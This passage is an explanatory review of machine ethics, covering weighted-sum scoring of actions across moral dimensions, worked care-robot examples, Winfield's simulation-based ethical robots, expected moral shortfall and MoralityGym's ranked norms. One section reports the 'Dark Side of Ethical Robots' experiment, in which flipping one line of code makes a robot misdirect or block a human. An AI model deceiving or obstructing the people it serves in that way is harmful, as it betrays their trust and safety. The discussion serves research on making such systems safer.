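# Scoring actions on several moral dimensions in machine ethics, with weights that depend on context

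## What it means to score an action on several moral dimensions

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to design machines that act ethically when no person directs each step. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 such machines. Researchers give two main reasons for building them. Machines are taking over work in which people can get hurt, from driving to medicine, and society needs to be able to rely on how they behave. Trying to program a moral theory may also teach philosophers something about it. Some researchers would not let machines act alone where people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that a decision not to act also has a moral side.

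Many machines have moral effects without reasoning about morals. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cash machine, which deals honestly with customers because its programmers made it carry out transactions accurately, though nothing in it represents honesty. In 2006, the philosopher James Moor distinguished such machines, which he called implicit ethical agents, from explicit ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent contains some representation of moral principles and uses it to work out what to do, roughly as a chess program works out its legal moves from a representation of the board.

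The builder of an explicit agent must decide what it should consult. Zhong and colleagues sort existing systems by whether they use rules, consequences, virtues, or examples of human judgment. Some systems use more than one of these, so their builders need a way to combine the results. One way is to give each available action a separate score for each moral dimension. A moral dimension is one respect in which an action can be better or worse, such as its effect on other people. The difficulty also arises with today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues use the term "moral multidimensionality" for the fact that many moral and non-moral considerations bear on a moral decision and shift with context. They list it as one of three obstacles to finding out whether such a model is morally competent.

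### The general formula

Let *a* be an action open to the machine and *c* the context, meaning the facts of the situation that can change scores or weights, such as urgency, roles and uncertainty. On each of *n* dimensions the action gets a score, s₁(a, c) to sₙ(a, c). Zero is neutral and a negative score is bad. Each dimension also has a weight, w₁(c) to wₙ(c), a number for how much that dimension counts in the overall judgment. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the total:

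V(a, c) = w₁(c) × s₁(a, c) + w₂(c) × s₂(a, c) + … + wₙ(c) × sₙ(a, c)

The machine then takes the action with the highest total. This method is called the weighted sum, and it is the simplest aggregation rule, or way to turn several scores into a ranking or a choice.

Context affects both the scores and the weights in the formula. If a patient is bleeding, waiting does her more harm, so waiting gets a lower score. Her safety may also matter more relative to her privacy, which changes the weights. The action *a* affects only the scores, so the same weights apply to every action available to the machine in a given situation. People's judgments also vary with context. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) collected verdicts of blame, neutrality or support from 101 participants on 300 scenarios built around six core actions, to model how context changes an action's acceptability.

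Only the ratios between weights affect which action is chosen. Doubling every weight doubles every total, so the ranking stays the same. Designers therefore often pick weights that add up to one, which makes the total an average on the same scale as the scores. A weight also depends on the units of its dimension. If a designer multiplies every score for effects on others by ten and divides that dimension's weight by ten, no total changes. Readers therefore learn little from a reported weight of 0.4 for others' welfare unless they also know the scale on which it is scored.

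The same arithmetic appears in moral psychology. *Moral dimensionality*, an unpublished manuscript on why people judge themselves and others inconsistently, represents each option by a list of values and the situation by a list of importances, and combines the two into one number per option. That number sets the probability of choosing the option, so the best option is usually chosen, but not always. The two lists must have the same length, because every value someone notices in an option needs an importance, and every factor that matters in the situation needs a value for each option. A consideration nobody has noticed is in neither list, and adjusting the other importances cannot add it.

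A score can also be derived from an action's possible outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) defines a "moral consideration" as having four parts: a set of possible values of moral worth, a rule for assigning a value to each change in the world, a procedure that combines possible outcomes and their probabilities into one estimate, and a way of comparing estimates. For a utilitarian consideration, the values are real numbers that represent utility gained or lost. The definition also allows other kinds of values, but a weighted sum requires a number on every dimension.

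### Four dimensions

Four dimensions are enough to show how such a design works: effects on others, effects on the actor, fit with norms, and past experience. This working list has no official standing.

The first dimension covers an action's effects on everyone except the one who acts. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates an action's consequences. The article quotes the view that any plausible moral theory must take some account of consequences, even if other things also count. It is therefore reasonable to say that such a robot handles one kind of moral consideration, but not that it can determine the right action.

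The second dimension is the action's effect on the actor. Some theories count the actor's good the same as anyone else's, some count it for more, and some leave it out. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) gives every moral principle a subject, which is the agent alone, the other parties, or both, so a programmer can encode egoism or altruism as easily as an impartial theory. There is some reason to keep the actor's weight small. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, start from the idea that morally motivated behaviour should persist as the actor has to give up more. When they trained artificial agents by reward, agents whose reward included the good of others kept helping with less regard to how much more they had to give up than agents with more self-interested rewards.

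Norms, the third dimension, are shared rules about what one should or should not do. The systems surveyed by Zhong and colleagues take their norms from sources such as the principles of biomedical ethics, the laws of war and the British Highway Code. Experience, the fourth dimension, is what earlier cases suggest about similar actions. Balkenius and Canamero propose robots that develop moral principles by interacting with the environment, people and other robots. *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent* (2025) describes a cleaning robot, Sweepy, that combines norms fixed in advance with feedback from its users.

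*Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) explains human moral judgment in terms of the agent, the deed and the consequences. Here "agent" refers to character and intention, and has little to do with what the person loses by acting. The website Clearer Thinking uses a longer list of 15 dimensions, including loyalty, emotional pain, unfairness and impurity, and reports that the weight people give them varies with their politics and personality.

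The number of dimensions matters in practice because dimensions can overlap, which leads the machine to count the same fact twice. Suppose a robot's record holds several outcomes of calling for help against a patient's wishes that were bad mainly because the patients resented the broken confidence. The robot then counts the broken confidence against the action under both norms and experience. Even if the designer set the weight of norms carefully, the robot may in effect give them more weight than intended.

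### Older moral arithmetic

The idea of calculating in ethics is about three centuries old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, the first edition of the Scottish philosopher's *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) had a subtitle that included "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". In the book, Hutcheson held that people settle disputes over a practice by asking whether it or its contrary does more for the public good. For him, what produces more good than evil on the whole is good, and the actor's own good counts only as part of that whole, so it needs no separate dimension.

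Hutcheson cared about motive. He thought a useful action loses its moral beauty once we learn that no kind intention was behind it, while a failed attempt at kindness can be as admirable as a successful one. One of his formulas therefore measures a person's benevolence as B = M/A, where M is the amount of good done and A is the ability to do it. If two people do equal good, the one with less ability has shown more benevolence.

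Jeremy Bentham's calculus, published in 1789, was more detailed. Bentham told his readers to estimate the pleasures and pains an act would cause by their intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, among other things, and to add up the results for everybody affected. These are all properties of pleasure or pain that help measure a single quantity, so they are not separate moral dimensions.

The idea of several moral dimensions comes from W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930), which lists several prima facie duties, meaning duties that hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. They are to keep promises, repair wrongs, return kindnesses, be just, do good, improve oneself, and refrain from harm. Ross gave them no fixed ranking. Breaking a promise may be right when it relieves someone's distress and wrong when it merely saves trouble, and we can tell which duty is weightier only by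 judging the particular case. Ross compared the duties to forces acting on a body, whose movement depends on the net force. The comparison suggests that the duties can be added together, but he gave no units for their strength and no procedure for measuring it.

The general formula thus applies Bentham's arithmetic to Ross's list. Machine ethics drew on both philosophers as early as 2005, when Anderson, Anderson and Armen implemented a utilitarian system and a system of prima facie duties. Zhong and colleagues therefore list this work under both headings.

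### A care robot at night

The following example and its numbers are invented. A care robot finds its patient on the floor at night. She is awake, says she is all right, and asks it not to call anyone. The robot's program compares three actions.

| Action | Others (weight 0.4) | Actor (weight 0.1) | Norms (weight 0.3) | Experience (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 6 | −1 | −5 | −3 | 0.2 |
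| Stay and watch | 3 | −4 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Obey and go to recharge | −5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −0.3 |

Calling an ambulance helps the patient most if she is injured, which is why it scores 6. It has little effect on the robot, but it overrides the express wish of an adult who can speak for herself, and earlier calls of this kind went badly. Staying gives her some protection without calling anyone, but the robot misses a charge. The actor's score in this example covers battery, wear and fitness for the next task, and doesn't depend on whether a robot has interests of its own. Going off to recharge follows her request most closely but leaves her alone on the floor.

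For the ambulance, the sum is 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−3) = 2.4 − 0.1 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.2. For staying, it is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8, and for obeying, it is −2.0 + 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.3. The robot stays because staying has the highest sum.

It stays, although staying ranks first on only one dimension, experience, and last on another. A weighted sum often favours such compromises because a good score on one dimension can make up for a bad score on another. The weights determine how much is needed to make up the difference. Here, one point of benefit to others counts as much as two points of experience or four points of cost to the robot. Changing the weights can change the result. With four equal weights, for example, staying and obeying would tie at 0.75.

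The result also depends on the accuracy of the scores. Suppose the robot has missed a blow to the patient's head, and the true score of staying is −1 for her welfare instead of 3. The total for staying falls by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, to 0.2, which equals the total for calling an ambulance. If the true welfare score is any lower, the robot should have called one.

In some proposals, the designer picks the numbers. *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, a forum post on scoring choices for a future artificial general intelligence, says that its author chose the relative weights himself, and it calls some of the equations, including the one for a person's death, "zeroth order" approximations. Designers could ask other people instead, but their answers can change. *Moral dimensionality* describes an informal experiment, which the philosopher Peter Railton reported in 2017, about a driverless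 car that must either run over five pedestrians or hit a wall and endanger its rider. At first, 62% of 37 respondents said the car should not hit the wall. When asked whom they had pictured themselves as, 66% of 35 said the rider. A week later, only 37% of 33 said the car should not hit the wall. The groups were small and the design was loose, so the percentages deserve little trust, but the experiment shows how a score for "others" might depend on whose place the scorer imagines being in.

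The table leaves out an earlier step, in which somebody decided that the patient's request, her possible injury and the robot's battery matter and that other facts, such as the colour of the carpet, don't. A robot in a dark bedroom would have to work this out for itself. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests of language models for relying too heavily on scenarios in which the morally relevant features have already been picked out.

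Adding the scores would need a justification even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Under a weighted sum, the ambulance call loses 1.5 points for overriding the patient's wish, whether or not it saves her life, unless the designer changes the norm score or its weight. A weighted sum also allows enough benefit to make up for any breach of a norm. A designer who thinks that a competent adult's refusal settles the matter has to use another rule, such as one that compares actions on norms first and uses the other dimensions only to break ties. Under that rule, the robot would recharge instead of calling the ambulance.

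## Scoring consequences for other people and for the actor

A real care robot would need a way to produce scores like those in the table. For effects on people, the standard procedure is to predict each action's consequences, list everyone affected, rate the effect on each person, multiply each rating by its probability, and add up the products. This procedure comes from act utilitarianism, which *Utilitarianism for and against* describes as the view that an action's rightness depends only on how good or bad its consequences are in total. A designer who rejects utilitarianism can still use the procedure to score one dimension among several.

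### Jeremy

Jeremy, the utilitarian program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented in 2005, did only the multiplying and adding. Its input for each action was the number of people affected and, for each person, three estimates: how intense the pleasure or displeasure would be, on a scale from 2 to −2, how long it would last, for example in days, and how probable it was. The program then calculated

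Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

over everyone affected, and the action with the highest total counted as the right one.

Suppose the care robot's patient seems only bruised, and the robot can wake her daughter or wait until morning. The estimates below are invented.

| Action | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the daughter | Patient (comforted) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
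| Wake the daughter | Daughter (loses sleep) | −1 | 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wait until morning | Patient (in severe pain) | −2 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.3 |
| Wait until morning | Daughter (unaffected) | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Waking the daughter totals −0.4 and waiting totals −0.3, so Jeremy would recommend waiting. If the probability of severe pain were above 0.2 instead of 0.15, it would recommend waking her.

Multiplying intensity by duration can oddly make a long, mild harm outweigh a short, severe one. Ten minutes of the worst pain on the scale scores −2 × 1/144, or about −0.014, while a day of mild annoyance scores −1. The annoyance therefore counts about 72 times as much as the pain. A designer could widen the intensity scale, but would then have to make a moral judgment about how many hours of annoyance equal a minute of severe pain.

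Jeremy's makers thought that a machine might follow utilitarianism better than people do, because people tend to estimate instead of calculating, favour themselves and those close to them, and overlook some of their options. A machine has these advantages once it has estimates of the consequences, but obtaining those estimates is most of the work. The Andersons later moved on to systems with several duties. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2009) explain that a theory that looks only at likely consequences can justify violating one person's rights for a greater net good, and that it ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour.

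### Whose good counts

Jeremy gave everyone's pleasure the same importance. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, had already written down a more general formula:

Value of a situation = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or other good that person *i* gets, and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. These weights apply to people, not to dimensions as in the general formula. An egoist gives herself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives herself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, and a utilitarian weights everyone equally. Gips also considers giving more weight to people who are badly off, which would answer some of the complaints that utilitarianism is unjust. He suspects that most people give more weight to those they know.

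In the example, if the weight given to the patient is doubled because she is worse off than her daughter, the totals become 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 for waking the daughter and −0.6 for waiting. The robot would now wake the daughter, although its predictions are unchanged.

Separating the actor's term from the rest of Gips's sum gives a score for others and a score for the actor, the first two dimensions in the care robot's table. The designer must then decide whether the score for others is a total or an average. Suppose a robot can give ten neighbours one point of benefit each but loses four points itself. With the weights from the table, 0.4 for others and 0.1 for the actor, a total gives 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.6. An average gives 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0, the same as helping one neighbour with the same loss to the robot. A total seems better here because the number of people helped ought to matter,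 but it also makes the actor's loss matter less as that number grows.

Somebody must also decide who is on the list. Gips asks whether foetuses, whales, people in terminal comas and robots count as persons, and points out that societies have disagreed about women and foreigners. Leaving someone off the list has the same effect as giving that person a weight of zero, but it is harder to notice. Gips also sees a "tremendous problem of measurement", because nobody knows how to predict happiness in units that can be added across people, or even compared between them.

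### Robots that simulate harm

Scoring only physical danger makes the measurement easier. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) did this with the "consequence engine" that Robohub later described. The robot simulated each of its possible actions and rated the danger to everyone involved from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), so high numbers are bad, unlike on the scale used so far.

In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot has four possible moves.

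| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

The robot followed a simple rule. If the human was equally safe whatever the robot did, it chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it chose the action least dangerous for the human. It therefore moved ahead and to the right, and bumped into the human.

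A weighted sum would usually give the same answer here. Moving right adds four points of danger for the robot and removes six for the human, so the sum favors it unless the robot's danger is weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as the human's. The two methods differ more in other cases. Winfield's rule would have the robot accept its own destruction to reduce the human's danger from 4 to 3. If two actions tied for protecting the human best, the rule as written would not prefer the one that spared the robot.

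Winfield and colleagues tested the design with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second e-puck, which could not detect the hole, played the human. Twice a second, the first robot's software simulated about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead. On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When the "human" headed for the hole, the robot left its path, came close enough to trigger the "human" robot's collision avoidance, and turned it away in every run.

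The researchers then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, at equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time and both of them 9% of the time. In one run that the researchers show, the scores for the two rescues were equal, and the robot went back and forth until it was too late for either. *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) calls this "dithering". The robot succeeded by chance, when small differences in starting time and position made the software detect one danger first.

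A rule such as "always save the person on the left" would presumably have rescued more people. The researchers deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That is reasonable when the question is whom to save, but almost any moral view would prefer saving one person at random to saving neither, so the failure has more to do with acting on tied scores than with ethics.

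Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall and added obedience to the scores. They took their priorities from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect humans first, obey them second, and protect itself third. For each action, the software predicted how far from a dangerous place each robot would end up, and turned that distance *d* into a safety score:

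Safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

With distances in metres, the score is about 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 centimetres away and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. Beyond that, extra distance adds little. Vanderelst and Winfield picked the two constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

The software then combined the scores into one number, the desirability of the action:

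- If the human's safety was 0.75 or less, desirability was equal to the human's safety.
- If the human's safety was above 0.75, desirability was the robot's own safety plus a term for obedience, which was higher for following an order than for ignoring it.

The difference between obeying and disobeying was larger than any difference in the robot's own safety, so an order could send the robot into danger. The software switched to the best action only if that action's desirability was at least 0.2 higher than the next best action's. This margin kept the robot from switching actions over differences too small to matter.

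Four experiments tested the priorities, and the published plots show five trials of each. When nobody was in danger and the robot had no order, it turned away from the dangerous place. When ordered to go there, it went. When the "human" walked towards danger, the robot stepped in, although this brought it closer to the danger than the "human" was. When it had also been ordered to go elsewhere, it carried out the rescue first and then obeyed. Vanderelst and Winfield used the same code throughout and changed only the robots' goals and the location of the danger, so they did not tune the function to each case. However, the conditions were easy because the "human" walked in a straight line at less than half the robot's top speed.

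The function can also go wrong in a case the experiments did not include. Suppose the robot has no order to follow, and one action would leave the human's safety at 0.9 and the robot's at 0.1. Because the human's safety is above the threshold, the robot's safety sets the action's desirability, which is at most 0.1. Another action would leave the human's safety at 0.4, below the threshold, so its desirability is 0.4. The robot would choose the second action, which is worse for the human, against the stated aim of putting human safety first. This happens because desirability measures the human's safety below the threshold and something else above it, yet the software compares the values as if they were on one scale.

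### What a machine can lose

The actor's score in these robots mostly represented damage. In the e-puck trials, positions closer to the robot's goal also scored better. A designer could include energy, as in the care robot's table, or the owner's interests, such as the cost of repairs. The meaning of a weight for "the actor" depends on which of these the score includes.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how much depends on the way a program scores outcomes for the actor and for others. In their version of a shell game, one of two buttons on the floor earned a reward and the other a penalty. One robot knew which was which, but a second robot, playing the human, did not. The first robot could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button, and its software predicted how each action would turn out for both players. The researchers then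 changed the one line of code that combined the two players' outcomes into a single value.

When the value was the human's outcome, the robot pointed out the right button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. When the value was the robot's own outcome, the robot went to the right button itself and blocked the human if she was heading there. When the value was the negative of the human's outcome, the robot pointed her to the wrong button, though it gained nothing by doing so. In Gips's terms, the weights for the human and the robot were 1 and 0 in the first case, 0 and 1 in the second, and −1 and 0 in the third.

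Vanderelst and Winfield admit it is hardly surprising that reversing a sign reverses behaviour, but they worry that a robot able to predict what is good for people can also predict what is bad for them. A dishonest manufacturer or a hacker would then need to change little to make the robot do harm. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They also expect that competitive robots would work for the benefit of those who programmed them, so the gain that the program records as the actor's would go to someone else.

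A hypothetical case can help show whether the actor's score is a moral score at all. Suppose a robot is due for scrapping tomorrow, nobody will need it before then, and no one would pay for any damage. If its destruction today still counts as bad, the designer is treating the robot as something that matters for its own sake. If not, the score in ordinary cases only stands in for the interests of people, such as the owner who pays for repairs and the patients who need the robot next week. Their interests belong under effects on others, and counting them again under the actor gives them extra weight. A score for the actor may still be a useful shortcut, because predicting damage to a robot is easier than predicting everything that would follow from it.

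A designer who wants to count effects on the robot for its own sake must first decide what moral status it has. *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (Anderson, 2005) recommends starting with programs that only advise people, partly because they do not require this decision. Such a program would still need to score consequences for the actor, but the actor would be the person asking for advice, whose losses clearly matter.

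### Must the actor always make the sacrifice?

Most people think that giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable but that keeping both is not wrong. Philosophers call such a sacrifice supererogatory, meaning that it is good but not a duty. If the stranger gains more than the donor loses, however, an impartial sum gives donation the higher total and so makes it the right action rather than an optional one. Gips points out that, by this reasoning, a person about to eat in a restaurant ought to spend the money on starving children instead, and a person on the way to the cinema ought to send the ticket price to a vaccination charity.

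There are good reasons to give the actor's own losses some extra weight. People have only one life, and they can't carry out long-term plans if any stranger's need may interrupt them. Gips also reports that critics doubt anyone could live by utilitarianism full-time, and a morality that almost nobody can follow gives poor guidance.

Giving the actor's losses extra weight does not by itself make a sacrifice optional, however. Suppose that when someone helps a stranger, the stranger gains 6 points and the helper loses 5. With equal weights, the total is 6 − 5 = 1, so helping is required. If the helper's loss counts one and a half times, the total is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, and helping becomes the worse action. To give the helper a choice, a designer could calculate the total with every weight for the actor between 1 and 1.5 and permit any action that comes out best under at least one of them. Both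 helping and not helping would then be permissible. If the helper lost only 3 points, helping would come out best under all of these weights and would be a duty.

The case for letting a machine claim the same permission is much weaker. A present-day care robot has no life plans to protect, and if it does not suffer, a sacrifice does it no harm in the relevant sense. Gips observes that few human beings live as moral saints "but a robot could", and imagines a government or a philanthropist sending out thousands of such robots to help people. The permission would also be easy to abuse. To save money, a company could program its robot to put a high value on its own battery and describe this as self-respect.

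A robot may still have reason to protect itself. If it wrecked itself to spare someone a stubbed toe, its other patients would be left without help, and their loss is a reason for it to hold back. That reason concerns other people, so it doesn't depend on giving the actor special permission to protect itself. If machines turned out to have interests of their own, the argument would have to be reconsidered, because the reasons for sparing people might then apply to machines too. Gips is unsure that we would like living among robot saints.

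### Rare disasters

Multiplying scores by probability can favour an action that risks disaster. Suppose the care robot could lift its patient back into bed. Lifting her has a 98% chance of going well, which scores 6, and a 2% chance of worsening an unseen spinal injury, which scores −100. The expected score is 0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × (−100) = 3.88. If staying beside her is certain to score 3, a robot that maximises the expected score will lift her.

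Jeremy would have had particular trouble with this case. It took one intensity and one probability for each person, so its user could enter the likely comfort or the unlikely injury but not both. Its intensity scale also stopped at −2, so only duration could distinguish a broken back from a bad bruise.

A designer who cares more about disasters could score each action by the average of its worst cases, known in finance as expected shortfall. For lifting the patient, the worst 10% of cases are the 2% that end in injury and another 8% that go well. Their average is (0.02 × (−100) + 0.08 × 6) / 0.10 = −15.2, far below the 3 for staying, so the robot would stay. This is less extreme than judging each action by its single worst outcome. If the chance of injury were one in 10,000, the average of the worst 10% would be about 5.9 and the robot would lift her, whereas a robot that considered only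 the worst outcome would still refuse. The percentage the designer chooses determines how much ordinary benefit the robot gives up for protection against rare harm.

Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026), in *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, apply this measure to moral scores. They start with a weighted sum, the ethical judgement EJ, which covers more than consequences. Its inputs are the severity, utility and duration of the consequences, the intention behind the action, and the principles that it upholds or violates. Three weights set the importance of consequences, duty and virtue. A threshold τ, which depends on the context, separates acceptable judgements from bad ones. For *n* cases, the formula is

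EMS = min over τ of [ τ + 1/(1 − θ) × (1/n) × Σ max(τ − EJ(aᵢ), 0) ]

Each case below the threshold adds its shortfall to the sum, and cases above it add nothing. Aijaz and colleagues describe θ as the share of the morally worst cases to be covered. They multiply the result by a constant and add it to the error that a neural network is trained to reduce.

The printed formula has three problems. First, it starts with τ, but adapting the financial formula to scores on which low numbers are bad gives −τ. With a plus sign, lowering τ always lowers the result, so there is no minimum unless something else limits τ. Second, the formula divides by zero at θ = 1, although the paper reports results for that value. Third, EJ depends on facts about the applicants and not on the network's predictions, so the added term, as written, would be the same whatever the network predicted and could not affect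 its training. The working program must therefore have done something that the formula leaves out.

The tests used data on 770 university applicants and 32,582 loan applications. Aijaz and colleagues decided by hand which facts stood for which moral quantities. For university applicants, they measured the severity of a rejection by test scores and grades, and the principles upheld by test scores, grades, the personal statement and letters of recommendation. Grades and test scores therefore entered the moral judgement at least twice. They accept that other people might make different choices. Their neural networks had the following accuracies.

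| Method | University admissions | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No moral term | 98.30% | 91.94% |
| Expected Moral Shortfall, θ = 0.05 | 97.38% | 91.03% |
| Expected Moral Shortfall, θ = 0.08 | 94.11% | 89.01% |
| Expected Moral Shortfall, θ = 1.0 | 58.16% | 79.46% |
| Moral threshold overrides every decision | 57.86% | 69.46% |

At low values of θ, the network lost little accuracy. Aijaz and colleagues present this as a flexible compromise between accuracy and ethical competence, but they measured only accuracy. They expect overriding every decision to be the most ethical method and have not tested this. Accuracy could also stay high because the moral term hardly changes the network's decisions. Testing whether the method prevents disasters would require comparing outcomes for the worst-affected applicants with and without it.

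## Scoring social norms and past experience

The ambulance call in the care robot's table scored −5 on norms and −3 on experience. To justify the norms score, a designer must know which norms apply in the patient's bedroom, how strong they are, and how seriously the call would break them. For the experience score, the robot needs a record of earlier nights and a way to convert it into a number.

### What people do and what they demand

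*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a particular context. The instruction counts as a norm only if enough people in a community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of each other.

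A machine that learned norms only by watching people would mistake common habits for rules and miss rules that people care about but often break. If hurried carers rarely knock before they enter a room, a robot that copied them would walk in on patients, although the same carers might well say that one ought to knock. Malle and colleagues point out that people may keep demanding something strongly while fewer and fewer of them do it, and that almost everyone may follow a weak norm because it benefits them.

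Norms also depend heavily on the setting. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they collected applied to only one scene. Agreement on the eight leading norms ranged from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth. These agreement figures seem to measure how many people stated a norm, not how many obey it. A robot that uses such a list must first recognise where it is, or it will score its actions by the wrong norms.

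English has words for degrees of demand, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required", and people largely agree on their order. Malle and colleagues express the degree as a number *d*, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. A designer could convert it to a score between −10 and 10:

Norm score = 20 × (d − 0.5)

The norm scores in the care robot's table would then correspond to 0.25 for calling an ambulance against the patient's wishes, 0.6 for staying with her, and 0.7 for doing as she asked and going to recharge.

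An average can mislead when a community is divided. If half of its members think that a robot must always call for help and the other half think that it must never override a refusal, *d* is 0.5, the same as for an action that nobody minds. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to attach a confidence interval to each value. If the interval were wide, the designer would at least know not to treat the action as harmless.

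### Breaking a rule badly

The number *d* doesn't distinguish a small breach from a large one. The robot could go against the patient's wishes by calling her daughter, or by calling an ambulance and reading her whole medical history to the dispatcher. Both break her confidence, but reading out the history is plainly worse. Malle and colleagues describe a planning method that tries to obey as many norms as possible and gives a larger penalty for breaking a stronger norm or breaking one for longer.

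Some duties apply only after another duty has been broken. If the robot calls someone without the patient's consent, it should tell the patient and pass on no more than necessary. An article on Robohub discusses these "contrary-to-duty" obligations, which cause problems for many basic methods of safe reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error with numerical rewards, and the safe variety adds constraints that the agent must satisfy. Once the robot has broken a constraint such as "never call without consent", that constraint gives it no reason to limit the damage. The article describes a technique called the Restraining Bolt as more promising, because it steers an agent towards stated rules while the agent pursues its own goal.

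### Norms as costs in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 simulated dilemmas for training and testing agents on ordered norms. The dilemmas are variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes in a way that harms others. The agent moves around a grid, can pull levers and push characters, and earns 100 points for reaching a goal. The program evaluates the agent's moral conduct separately, so an agent can do its task well and still break every norm.

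A norm in MoralityGym has four parts:

- a label for some pattern of behaviour or outcome, such as harming a person by pushing
- a measure, from 0 to 1, of how far the agent's behaviour shows this pattern
- a number for the norm's strength, which must differ from that of every other norm
- a marker for whether the norm prescribes or prohibits the pattern

The agent's score on a norm equals the measure if the norm prescribes the pattern, and one minus the measure if the norm prohibits it. Rosen and colleagues adapted this scheme from work by Bello and Malle, in which the measure was how common a behaviour is in a community. In MoralityGym it is how often the agent behaves that way, so the program has no record of what people do, and the designer decides how strong each norm is.

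The norms form a chain from strongest to weakest. The weakest has a weight of 1, and each weight above it follows from the weights below:

Next weight up = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

Here β is the smallest difference in scores that the designer considers significant. With β = 0.01, a chain of two norms has weights of 200 and 1, and a chain of three has weights of 20,200, 200 and 1. In a chain of six, the top weight is about 21 billion. The agent's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on the norms. The weights are so unequal that stronger norms almost always take priority.

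In one scenario, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so the trolley kills three others instead, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills him and saves the five. One norm prohibits harming a person by pushing, and the other prohibits deaths, measured as a share of five. The formula gives the following overall scores.

| Action | Deaths | Score if the ban on pushing comes first | Score if reducing deaths comes first |
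|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Swapping the two norms changes the best action from flipping the switch to pushing the bystander, as it should. But when the ban on pushing comes first, an agent that lets five people die scores only 0.002 less than one that flips the switch. An agent can therefore get a nearly perfect-looking score of 0.995 even when it could have prevented two deaths without pushing anyone.

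During training, MoralityGym turns norm violations into costs. If the agent breaks a norm about an event, such as pushing someone, the cost is the norm's full weight the first time and zero for repeats in the same episode. For norms about amounts of harm, the cost is proportional to the harm done. If three of a possible five people come to harm, for example, the cost is three fifths of the weight. Pushing a second person therefore adds no cost under the norm against pushing, but any extra death still adds to the cost of harm.

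The printed cost formula adds the penalty for harm at every time step, but the accompanying text describes it as a single contribution to the total. If the program followed the formula literally, a death early in an episode would add more to the total than the same death near the end.

Rosen and colleagues leave a norm out of the calculation for a scenario unless at least two ways of behaving would get different scores on it. When all the characters are human, norms about animals are left out because every agent would score 1 on them. Including them would raise every agent's score and make the agents look more alike. This rule works for comparing agents, but it can only select from norms that are already in the chain. If the agent had promised to keep the bystander safe, the promise would not change its score, because none of the four chains in the experiments includes a norm about promises.

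The Utility chain ranks reducing harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. The Dual-Process chain adds a ban on directly harming members of each group, and places it just above the norm about total harm to that group. Two further chains add a norm against harm to the agent itself. Rosen and colleagues compared five agents:

- Random picked its actions by chance.
- PPO, named after a standard learning method, learned from the task reward alone.
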